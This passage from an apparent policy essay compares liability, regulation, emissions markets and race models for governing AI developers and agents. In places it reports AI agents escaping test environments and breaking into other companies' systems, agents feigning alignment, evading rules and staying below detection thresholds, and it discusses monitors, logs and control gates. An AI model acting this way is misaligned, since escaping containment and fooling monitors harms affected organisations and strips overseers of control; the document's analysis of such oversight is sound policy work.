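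The theory makes the demanding assumptions that the agent behaves as if it had stable preferences and knew its own capabilities, and that the overseer commits to the rules in advance. The cap example also assumes that the overseer knows how bias varies with capability, which nobody knows for real models. The theory is static, as Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a real overseer would revise the rules after seeing what agents did. The asymmetry also applies only to capability. An agent can pretend to share its overseer's goals, so a good record on alignment tests is weaker evidence than a good score on a hard problem.

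### Institutions that learn

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, argues in a November paper that preventing harm is only part of what institutions for agents should do. They should also help groups of agents correct their mistakes, while people decide what the groups are for. He draws seven principles from research on human institutions:

- Agents that benefit from a shared resource should contribute to it.
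- Those with authority should give reasons for their decisions, and others should be able to appeal.
- Separate bodies should handle tasks that need different standards.
- Judgments should come from independent sources.
- Criticism should lead to corrections.
- People should set the goals and the acceptable risks, and leave agents some freedom over methods.
- The institution should monitor its own effects and change its rules.

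His main example is scientific publishing by AI agents. An agent's operator would earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers well. Reviewers would record their opinions before seeing one another's. They would also come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, since ten copies of one model may all make the same mistake and their agreement would be little more informative than a single opinion.

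The last principle departs most from Institutional AI, whose graph stays fixed while the agents act. Törnberg expects agents to develop informal habits that get around formal rules, as the agents in the July break-in did. He proposes running matched groups of agents under different rules and revising the rules based on the results, while people remain responsible for the goals. This is sensible, but he reports no such experiments yet, and the journal he describes as an illustration is his own.

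He also notes that operators can weaken sanctions by copying or replacing agents. Suppose that 25 of the 30 points in the earlier sanction come from business lost during a suspension. If the operator can replace the suspended agent with a fresh copy the same day, the sanction falls to 5 points, and a 40% chance of losing 5 points is no deterrent. Törnberg would therefore hold an identifiable person or organisation accountable for each agent.

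### Who writes and enforces the rules

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose similar accountability on a larger scale. They consider the possibility that human-level general ability will first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. They want such agents to trade inside a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, live monitoring, and outside regulation. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-stakes task, it would deposit assets that it would forfeit for malicious or negligent conduct.

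Tomašev and colleagues would keep the exact triggers for intervention secret, because agents could learn to stay just below a known threshold. Pierucci and colleagues would make everything public, so that agents can work out the consequences and outsiders can check the enforcer. The best compromise is probably to publish the prohibitions and penalties, hide the detection thresholds from agents, and let an independent inspector see them.

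The enforcer may also be dishonest. In another study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents in their town among three organisations, one of which ran the central system. When that organisation cheated, the system allowed 71 crimes by the organisation's agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of their false reports about innocent agents. A shared record that each organisation verified for itself prevented both the crimes and the false convictions in 10 runs. The victims kept filing unsuccessful complaints, and none proposed removing the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it.

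A shared record is most useful when agents belong to different companies. It would have helped less in July, when one company ran all the agents and the system that scored them. Someone outside that company would need a copy of the log and the power to act on it, which again raises the problem of who checks the enforcer.

### Outside the governed setting

Rules of this kind bind agents only where the enforcer controls what they can do. A market operator can suspend an agent from its own market, but can't stop it from trading elsewhere or breaking into another company's computers. The Hugging Face attackers had left the environment that was supposed to contain them, so fines imposed inside it would have had little effect on them.

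Tomašev and colleagues write that a completely sealed market would be safest, but agents are valuable because they affect the outside world, and every connection to it is a possible way out. They suggest putting a monitored gate on each connection and having people approve important actions, but warn that agents could overwhelm these reviewers. If 1,000 agents each request one approval an hour and a careful decision takes five minutes, more than 80 reviewers would have to be on duty at all times.

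Owners may also prefer to keep their agents out of a governed market, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. A market that requires these checks could therefore lose business to one that doesn't. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will command higher prices, but that depends on buyers caring about harms that may fall on someone else. A government could instead make owners liable for what their agents do in any setting, and forbid banks, cloud providers and other essential services from dealing with agents that have no registered owner. Courts and regulators can enforce these obligations against people and companies even when an agent has left the governed setting.

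## Rules against incentives: direct comparisons in theory and in the field

A government that wants developers to isolate their test systems can either require a standard of isolation or charge developers each time an agent escapes. Economists have compared these approaches for half a century. A regulator in India has also tried a version of each at the same time, on similar factories.

### Shavell's four conditions

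Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether a society should make injurers pay after an accident or set safety rules beforehand: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability leaves decisions about care to the injurer, so it works best when the injurer understands the risk better than officials do. A developer usually knows more about its own models and security than anyone else. But government weapons experts may know much more about which steps in making a pathogen most terrorists fail at, and therefore which of a model's answers are dangerous. These differences in knowledge favour liability for faulty products and quite possibly regulation for weapons risks.

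A developer can pay for a chatbot's bad advice but not for a catastrophe, so the second condition favours rules for the largest harms.

Injurers often avoid lawsuits when nobody can trace the harm to them. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gives the example of lung cancer, which might come from a workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes. Similarly, a hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model, if any, helped the attacker. Victims of AI-written fraud may each lose too little to sue.

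Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm, whereas a regulator has to check careful companies too. This matters less for frontier AI, because there are few developers to check. An oversight system that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if it cut the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points.

The conditions therefore mostly favour liability for ordinary harms from AI products and rules for catastrophes. The main argument for using liability for catastrophes as well is the developer's better knowledge.

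Shavell's mathematical model adds the chance of a lawsuit, q, to the judgment-proof problem. An injurer chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the probability of an accident, h is the harm and y is the injurer's assets. The regulator doesn't know each injurer's h, so it sets one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safest injurers and too lenient for the most dangerous.

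In his worked example, the possible harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best single standard requires about $86 of care.

| Injurer's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better policy, if society uses only one | Best standard if society uses both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86 |

In the top two rows, society does best with both policies and a lower standard, because fear of a lawsuit leads the more dangerous injurers to do more than the standard requires. In the bottom row, nobody does more than the standard requires, so liability adds nothing.

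An injurer in the bottom row can still pay 60% of the worst possible harm, but a developer with $20 billion in assets could pay only 2% of a $1 trillion loss. A legislature therefore shouldn't relax a standard for catastrophic risk on the ground that victims can sue.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give a different reason for setting standards beforehand. Courts make mistakes, and the risk of an unpredictable judgment can discourage companies from useful innovation. They argue that a company that meets the standard should be exempt from liability in some situations and face only smaller penalties in others. This is the best economic argument for a safe harbour, but it depends on officials being able to judge beforehand how risky a company is, which is hard when the company is a frontier developer.

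### When a limit beats a price

Governments can also charge for risky conduct before any harm occurs, for example through a tax. Shavell points out that officials have to set the tax while they are still uncertain how much harm there will be, whereas a court deciding liability can wait until the harm has happened.

In 1974, the economist Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator that doesn't know companies' costs should set a price or fix a quantity. In his model, the expected advantage of the price is

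Δ = σ²(c − b) / 2c²,

where:

- σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about the cost of another unit of care.
- c is how quickly that cost rises as the company takes more care.
- b is how quickly the benefit of another unit falls.

The price is better if Δ is positive, and the fixed quantity is better if it is negative. Guerreiro and colleagues explain the second case in an earlier version of their paper: when the cost of another unit changes little, a small error in the price causes a large and harmful change in what companies do.

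Suppose the regulator thinks ten weeks of testing is best for a new model. The tenth week costs the developer about $20 million and prevents $20 million of expected harm. Each further week costs $2 million more than the one before, so c is 2. The regulator's estimate of the weekly cost is equally likely to be $4 million too high or $4 million too low, so σ² is 16.

The regulator could require ten weeks of testing or pay the developer $20 million for each week it tests. With the payment, the developer would test for eight weeks if its costs were high and twelve if they were low. If each week prevents only $0.5 million less harm than the one before, this flexibility is useful, and the payment is better by $3 million. If each week prevents $10 million less, stopping at eight weeks is a serious mistake, and the ten-week requirement is better by $16 million.

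A sharp threshold of harm is an extreme version of the second case. Suppose a developer's security either keeps out a foreign intelligence service or doesn't. The last improvement needed to keep it out prevents nearly all the harm, and further improvements prevent very little. A price set slightly too low could leave the model's weights open to theft, so requiring a specific level of security is safer.

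This argument works only if officials know roughly where the threshold is. Suppose that testing for less time than the threshold would cause $200 million of harm, and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 5 to 15 weeks. Each week of testing in that range then prevents the same $20 million of expected harm. This makes b zero, so the formula favours the price even though the threshold is sharp.

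Very large harms restore the case for a limit. If stopping short would cost $2 billion, each week would prevent $200 million of expected harm, far more than the week costs, so officials could simply require all fifteen weeks.

### Release, trial or withdrawal

Unlike Shavell's and Weitzman's models, the May 2026 version of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues lets people learn about the risk before deciding. In the first of two periods, the developer can release its product to everyone or to a limited number of users. In the second, it can release the product widely or withdraw it.

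Let v be what the product is worth to a user, after any harm to that user, and let e be the harm that one person's use does to each of N households. Release is good for society if

v ≥ (N + χ)e.

The term χ is the developer's own exposure to the harm. It is 1 if the developer suffers as much as one household and 0 if it doesn't suffer at all. An unregulated developer releases the product whenever v ≥ χe, so it ignores nearly all the harm.

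A trial with μ users produces useful evidence with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes useful evidence certain and α is less than 1. The first thousand users therefore raise the chance of useful evidence more than the next thousand do.

The model shows why the usual policies fail when officials use them alone:

- With approval but no trial, officials have to decide on what they already know. They may block a product that a trial would have shown to be safe.
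- With a compulsory trial but no approval, the developer still makes the final decision and may release a product that the trial showed to be harmful to others.
- With liability alone, a developer that is optimistic or judgment-proof will still be too bold.

A charge based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm does better. In the second period, the regulator can charge nothing if the product is safe enough and take all the revenue if it isn't. This works as well as an order, but the size of the trial is a difficulty.

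Suppose κ is a million users and α is ½. Each trial user gets $100 of value from the product and does $150 of harm to others, for a net loss of $50. Useful evidence is worth $40 million to society, because it may show that a wide release is safe. The best trial then has 160,000 users and a 40% chance of producing useful evidence. A developer that pays the full $150 per user bears the same net loss. But if it is more confident of a good result and values the evidence at $60 million, it will choose 360,000 users.

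The regulator can't correct the charge by asking how optimistic the developer is. The correction is smaller for pessimists, so a developer would have reason to pretend to be one.

Two-stage approval avoids this problem because the regulator sets the number of users directly. The regulator permits full release at once if the expected harm is low, and otherwise limits the first release to the best trial size. Guerreiro and colleagues also show that a tax could achieve the same result by confiscating the revenue of any developer that chose a different number of users, but such a tax is effectively a rule enforced by a fine.

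The result assumes a very capable regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using society's beliefs about risk, which the regulator shares in their model. If those beliefs are too pessimistic, the policy will block good products, and the model doesn't count this as a failure. The regulator also has to calculate the right trial size, which takes much the same knowledge as setting a good tax.

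Trials with users are also much better at finding common harms than rare ones. If a product causes a disaster once in every 10 million users, the chance that one occurs in a trial with 160,000 users is less than 2%. A trial also helps only if the developer can reverse the release, and a developer can't recall weights that the public has downloaded. Harm can also occur before any release, as it did when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. For the most dangerous models, officials would therefore need evidence from well-isolated tests before they allowed a trial with users.

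Developers sometimes run limited releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model, under the name Project Glasswing, to learn about the risks before a wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues see this as the kind of trial their model predicts, and it supports their view that developers will sometimes give up sales to learn. But their model also predicts that developers will make trials too large and release the product too readily afterwards, and one voluntary trial can't show whether that is true.

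Some economists disagree about whether delaying the adoption of AI is useful. In Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's model, as Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, so it gains by delaying adoption. Joshua Gans assumes that society learns by using the technology, which can justify faster adoption if adoption can be reversed. Each assumption probably holds for some risks. People learn about chatbot errors mostly by using chatbots, but experts can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and society shouldn't wait for an attack to find out.

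Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well when developers know much more than regulators, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce damages. In an extension of his model, Shavell similarly finds that regulation does better if officials know the risk is much larger than companies think. Much of the dispute is therefore about whose risk estimates are better.

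### An emissions market in Surat

The best field evidence comes from Surat, an industrial city in Gujarat. *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 318 large coal-burning plants there, conducted with the state regulator that had taken part in the earlier audit trial. All the plants had to install monitors that continuously measured the particulates (fine dust and soot) leaving their chimneys.

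The researchers randomly assigned 162 plants to a new emissions market. The other 156 stayed under the ordinary rules, which limit the concentration of particulates in a plant's exhaust and rely on occasional visits by inspectors. The trial ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a long break for COVID-19. The market worked as follows:

1. The regulator capped the plants' total emissions, at first at 280 tons a month and later at 170.
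2. It issued permits for one kilogram each. Plants got 80% of them free, in proportion to their capacity, and could buy the rest at auction.
3. Plants traded permits with one another. The market price was usually between 5 and 16 rupees.
4. After each period of four to six weeks, any plant without enough permits paid 200 rupees for every kilogram it was short. The regulator took the fine from a deposit that the plant had paid in advance.

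Greenstone and colleagues illustrate the gains from trade with two real plants under false names. If each could emit 1,090 kilograms, cutting one more kilogram would cost Surat Polyfilm about 6 rupees and Mahadev Textiles about 14. At a permit price of 11.25 rupees, Surat Polyfilm would cut its emissions to 366 kilograms and sell 724 permits to Mahadev Textiles. Total pollution would stay the same, and both plants would save money. The regulator wouldn't have to know either plant's costs.

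Plants in the market emitted 20% to 30% less than the others. They held enough permits 99% of the time, whereas only 66% of the same plants had met the ordinary concentration limit before the trial. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market cut the running costs of pollution control by 11% for the same total emissions. They expect that if the regulator extended the market to all 906 plants in the city that burn solid fuel, the benefits from longer lives would be at least 25 times the costs.

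Not all of these results show the effect of trading. The regulator lowered the cap during the trial, and even the original cap turned out to be stricter than the ordinary rules. A fixed limit for each plant, with the same monitors and fines, might have reduced pollution just as much. The compliance figures aren't directly comparable because the two groups had different obligations: a plant in the market could comply by buying permits. The cost saving is the best evidence for trading itself, though it was estimated from a model of 8,433 bids rather than taken from the plants' accounts.

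The market depended on a regulator willing to enforce it. In an earlier randomised trial, the monitors alone had no effect on pollution. Under the ordinary rules, the regulator couldn't use the monitors' readings to penalise a plant, but in the market the readings determined how much each plant owed.

Two plants exceeded their permits in the first period, and the regulator fined both. When one failed to post its deposit, the regulator ordered it to close. The plant reopened two weeks later, after posting the deposit and paying 652,000 rupees, more than ten times the cost of enough permits. Greenstone and colleagues believe that this early enforcement and the fixed formula for fines made the threat credible.

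The regulator also made it expensive to switch off a monitor by filling any gap in a plant's data with an estimate that grew more punitive as the gap grew. Applying this rule still took some judgment. After the lockdown, 37 plants would have been in breach because of high estimates for a period when many of them weren't operating, so the regulator gave them extra permits.

Surat's market therefore combined a limit on total pollution, prices that guided how much each plant cut its pollution, and a regulator that could close a factory. The market is good evidence that incentives can make a regulator more effective, but not that incentives can replace a regulator.

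### A monitor for AI

Chimney monitors cost about $5,000 per plant per year and measure almost exactly what the regulator wants to reduce. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring the risk from a frontier model, and the closest substitutes each have a serious weakness.

| Possible measurement | What it would capture | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power used in training | The size of the training run | Gives no credit for safeguards |
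| Agents' escapes from test environments | Some losses of control | Depends on the developer's logs, and escapes vary greatly in seriousness |
| Successful attacks by hired testers | Weak safeguards and poor security | Covers only the attacks that the testers try |

Computing power is the easiest to measure, but a permit market based on it would have the same fault as an earlier market in Chile. Regulators there couldn't measure particulates well enough, so they based the market on the capacity of plants' boilers. A plant got no credit for running its filters or changing its fuel, and the market eventually closed. In a market for computing power, a developer that spent $1 billion on safeguards would need as many permits as one that used the same computing power and spent nothing on them.

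Escapes from test environments are a better starting point because they are common enough to count, with more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone. A regulator could require continuous logs that neither the developer nor its agents can alter, deduct a charge from a deposit for each escape, and treat missing logs as escapes. More serious escapes would have to carry higher charges, so someone would have to judge how serious each one was.

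Trading the right to escapes would be a mistake, however, because an escape by a very capable agent could be far worse than one by a weak agent, whereas a kilogram of dust does much the same harm whichever plant in Surat emits it. A market might let the developer with the most dangerous agents buy the right to more escapes.

A government with reliable logs could run its own version of the Surat trial. Five developers are too few to divide into groups, but they run many tests, so officials could randomly assign each new test project to either a fixed isolation standard or a charge for escapes. They could then compare how many escapes occurred, how serious they were, and how much it cost to prevent them.

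### Whose forecasts come true

That trial would show which policy better prevents escapes. The wider dispute depends on whether developers or officials judge risk better, which a government could find out by collecting forecasts from both. Before each major release, the developer and a team of government testers would separately estimate the chance that the model would cause a serious incident within a year. An independent body would keep the forecasts sealed until the year was over. Nobody could use them to decide whether to allow the release, so neither side would gain much by misstating its estimate.

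Suppose that over 100 releases, developers put the risk of a serious incident at 5% on average and officials put it at 15%. If 15 serious incidents follow, the developers were almost certainly too optimistic, because the chance of 15 or more would be below 1 in 1,000 if the true risk were 5% and incidents were independent. Officials should then rely more on trials and approval, even for harms that developers can afford. If only five incidents follow, and the developers were also better at predicting which models would cause them, the case for charges and liability would be much stronger for harms that developers can afford. It would be no stronger for catastrophes, because a developer couldn't pay for a $1 trillion loss even if it had forecast the risk perfectly.

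## Competition between developers and between jurisdictions

Even a developer that forecasts its own risk perfectly may skip precautions if it fears a rival will finish first. Governments face a similar temptation to relax their rules, because a strict country may lose developers to a lax one. An oversight scheme that would work for one company in one country can fail under either pressure.

### A race between two developers

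*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers racing to build a powerful AI system. The first to finish wins a prize, B, which they split if they finish together. A careful developer needs W rounds of work, while a careless one works s times as fast but has a probability p_r of a disaster in which it loses everything it has earned.

If the prize is much larger than what developers earn along the way, their average payoffs per round are roughly:

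| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Careful developer | B/2W | 0 |
| Careless developer | (1 − p_r)sB/W | (1 − p_r)sB/2W |

Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if B/2W is more than (1 − p_r)sB/2W, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

But developers in the model learn by copying whoever is doing better. Care spreads only if it earns more on average against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. That requires B/2W to be more than (1 − p_r)(sB/W + sB/2W), or

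p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The dilemma zone lies between these two limits. If carelessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the zone covers risks from about 0.33 to about 0.78. Below 0.33, both developers gain by taking the risk, and above 0.78, the danger to themselves makes them careful.

Suppose the prize is $10 billion, a careful developer needs 100 rounds, and the risk is 0.6. Two careful developers earn $50 million each per round, and two careless ones earn $30 million each. But a careless developer racing a careful one earns $60 million and leaves its rival with nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by being careless whatever the other does, so both are careless and earn $30 million per round instead of $50 million.

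A developer that falls behind in the opening round never catches up, so starting carefully and then copying the rival's last move doesn't help here, though it sustains cooperation in many repeated games. More rivals make things worse, because at least one of them is more likely to be careless and win. With five developers, the upper limit rises from 0.78 to 0.94.

The calculation of the best outcome counts only the developers' own payoffs, so it understates the problem for catastrophes. If a disaster also causes harm H to everyone else, care is better for society whenever the risk exceeds (1 − 1/s)/(1 + H/B). With $90 billion of outside harm, that threshold falls from 33% to about 3%. The developers would still be careless at risks up to 78%, because they would ignore the outside harm.

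### Speed limits, penalties and rewards

A government could try to change the race by limiting careless developers' speed, penalising them, or rewarding careful ones. The table shows each policy's effect in the $10 billion example, in millions of dollars per round.

| Policy | Careful developer's payoff against a careful / careless rival | Careless developer's payoff against a careful / careless rival | Where developers settle |
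| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 / 0 | 60 / 30 | Carelessness |
| Limit that cuts the speed advantage to 1.1 | 50 / 0 | 44 / 22 | Carelessness |
| Limit that removes the speed advantage | 50 / 50 | 20 / 20 | Care |
| Expected penalty of 25 for carelessness | 50 / 0 | 35 / 5 | Care |
| Reward of 25 for care | 75 / 25 | 60 / 30 | Care |

In this model, a partial speed limit fails because even a slight lead wins the whole prize. Real races are less extreme, so a partial limit would probably do some good.

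The penalty and the reward each have to exceed $20 million a round. Paying two careful developers $25 million each a round for 100 rounds would cost $5 billion, whereas a penalty that deters everyone costs little beyond the inspectors. The penalty also has to apply to carelessness itself. Liability for the disaster would add nothing, since a developer that suffers one has already lost everything. Taking away a careless developer's sales income for a round also helps little, because Han and colleagues find that this doesn't move either limit when the prize is large.

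The penalty needed to deter carelessness grows with the prize. For a $100 billion prize, the expected penalty would have to exceed $200 million a round. The FRONTIER Act's top fine is $10 million a day, or $70 million a week. If a round lasts a week, that fine would deter carelessness in the $10 billion race as long as officials caught more than two in seven cases. In the $100 billion race, the fine would be too small even if they caught every case.

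A limit that removes the speed advantage works however large the prize is, as long as developers obey it. This is the best argument for orders over prices in a race. But an order backed only by a fine is in effect a price, so a regulator also needs a way to stop a training run directly, such as ordering the data centre to cut off the computing power.

Developers can also discipline one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a careful developer that can slow a careless rival, for example by reporting its misconduct, but loses some of its own speed in doing so. If both slow by 0.5 (half of a careful developer's normal speed), the upper limit of the dilemma zone falls from 0.78 to about 0.71. Careful developers can also help each other with staff or knowledge.

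In the simulations, punishment usually reduced carelessness in the dilemma zone more than rewards did. But strong punishment, unlike rewards, also suppressed fast development when the risk was low enough to be worth taking. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high. As in the verifier model, the case against punishment weakens when harm to outsiders is counted.

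### How many rivals, and what they know

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams of AI developers. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus precaution wins, and the probability that its system works safely equals its level of precaution. Enmity, e, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

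If none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its precautions by a small amount ε adds ε/n to its risk of disaster. The cut also raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth the level of enmity, e, times the team's level of precaution. These effects balance when the level of precaution is μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller, so teams take less care when there are more of them or more enmity between them.

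With e = 1 and μ = 4, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding teams can occasionally make the race safer. When e is 0.5, μ is 5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

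Transparency rules need care because rivals might learn how far behind they are if a developer publishes a report on what its unreleased models can do. Developers should send such reports to the regulator in confidence and publish information about their safeguards and incidents, which reveals less about who is ahead.

### When competition improves safety

Competition can also make companies invest more in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

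Tsoy finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit. Suppose a safer chatbot would raise one firm's profit by $28 million, including $6 million taken from its rival. The firm would pay up to $28 million for the improvement, although the industry would gain only $22 million.

The provider may invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit. If $80 million of safety training would be worth $100 million to the agencies, but the provider could recover only $60 million through its fees, it wouldn't do the training. Minimum safety standards raise investment in the model, though strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

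These results concern ordinary errors, not catastrophic risks. An agency with a bad chatbot soon hears from angry customers, whereas a frontier developer that skips precautions saves time immediately and may never face consequences for the risk it creates. A government can therefore rely more on competition to keep everyday products safe, while still setting standards for the companies that supply the underlying models.

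### Anthropic's pledge and its delay

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*). It dropped this promise on February 24, 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

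The race model predicts this reversal, because a careful developer earns nothing when competing with a careless one. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in freeing itself from the promise.

Anthropic's later conduct fits the model less well. After the summer's break-ins, it paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had endorsed an open letter on pacing AI development, and that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. The break-ins are at least as likely an explanation.

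Anthropic also began its six-week training delay in November without waiting for its rivals to do the same, but the delay probably did little to slow the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that it postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued during it. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The exact number deserves little trust because it comes from the group's own forecasting model, but delaying one training run should slow progress less than stopping research would.

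Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing so throughout a period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A small, repeated restriction on research might therefore cause more delay than a conspicuous pause.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much a developer gives up by pausing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of training and would use the computing power for other work. Evaluators with access to internal records could check this, and the White House accord encourages companies to admit them.

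Amodei argues that competition can also reward care, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks recruits who joined because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise the practices to get hired. The effect may be real, but it rewards only practices that recruits can see, and it wasn't strong enough to preserve the pause pledge.

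A joint pause would put each developer at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, but each would still gain by breaking it secretly. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine. Even if he is right, a regulator with inspectors could provide proof that every company is complying, which the companies can't easily give one another.

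### Developers that can leave

Koonin, a physicist and former official in the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* (2026) that domestic regulators have less power over AI developers than they might think. Koonin contrasts developers with banks, which can't escape their supervisors because they need a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that found supervision intolerable could move abroad, spread out its work or publish its models.

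His wider argument has three parts:

- **Verification:** Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and fissile material. A training run on rented computers looks much like weather forecasting, and anyone can copy a model's weights in seconds.
- **Self-interest:** Countries tend to keep agreements when that is cheap and break them when it isn't. Democracies would obey an AI treaty in public view, while authoritarian states could cheat.
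- **Benefits:** Doctors, farmers, teachers and many others gain from AI, so political support for restraint would be hard to sustain.

Koonin accepts domestic rules on how people use AI and would have developers keep detailed safety records for a government body to inspect. He opposes requiring approval before release and opposes a comprehensive treaty, but supports narrow agreements, such as one on AI systems that design biological weapons.

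He is right that no single country can control models the public has already downloaded, but he overstates how easily frontier developers can escape regulation. His example of a training run that inspectors couldn't recognise is for a model with 70 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier project. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing needs huge data centres, specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It can't move these quickly, and it would still want American and European customers after moving.

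### State laws and the European market

Within the United States, the argument is about whether federal law should preempt, or override, state laws. Koonin counts about 370 AI-related measures in state legislatures in 2026. In December 2025, the administration sought to preempt state regulation of AI through an executive order, and in March it urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. The June order on testing models kept developers' participation voluntary and specified that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

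A federal minimum is enough to stop states from attracting developers with lax rules and would leave stricter states free to act, although preemption would spare developers from meeting several versions of the same rule. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling". Mowshowitz agrees on frontier safety but would accept preemption on subjects such as content labelling. Congress should adopt a floor and override a state rule only where a developer can't obey both laws or where the federal duty is at least as strict.

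The European Union relies on the value of its market to make developers comply with its rules. Suppose a developer has $40 billion in turnover, $8 billion of it from Europe. The Commission could fine the developer up to $1.2 billion, but excluding it from the market would cost it $8 billion a year in sales. The threat of exclusion is powerful unless complying would mean losing a lead worth more than those sales. The developer might then leave, and Europeans would still be exposed to attacks by a model trained elsewhere.

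### How much delay China allows

American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage from Amodei quoted by StanislavKrym. This lead limits how much the United States can slow down alone without losing first place.

Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are shorter than a six-month lead, though the second would use up most of it.

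Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lead the United States could have. He would pause AI research soon to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and would combine cooperation on safety with export controls on chips. He credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could help prevent either country from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, though it couldn't verify a slowdown.

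Fear of China is a weak argument against modest delays, but a strong one against very long delays by the United States alone. Export controls may lengthen the American lead, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate.

### Orders and prices across borders

A regulator's order and a price reach different developers in different ways:

| | Order | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domestic developer | Can stop training and internal use as well as sales | Can charge for all of these, but the developer may pay and continue |
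| Foreign developer with local customers | Can block its sales | Can make a charge, deposit or insurance a condition of sale |
| Foreign developer with no local customers or assets | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Weights the public has downloaded | Can't recall every copy | Might reach the original developer, but few of the users |

How well both tools work on a foreign developer depends on how much it values the market. If it earns $2 billion a year there, it can't lose much more than that from either a sales ban or a charge. The order's main advantage is at home, where it can halt a dangerous training run before anyone sells anything.

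Whether a developer relocates depends mainly on how much a rule costs it over time. If moving abroad would cost $5 billion, a six-week halt that costs $1 billion won't make the developer leave. A charge of $1 billion a year might, if the developer expects to pay it for ten years, and so might a permanent ban on something its rivals are free to do.

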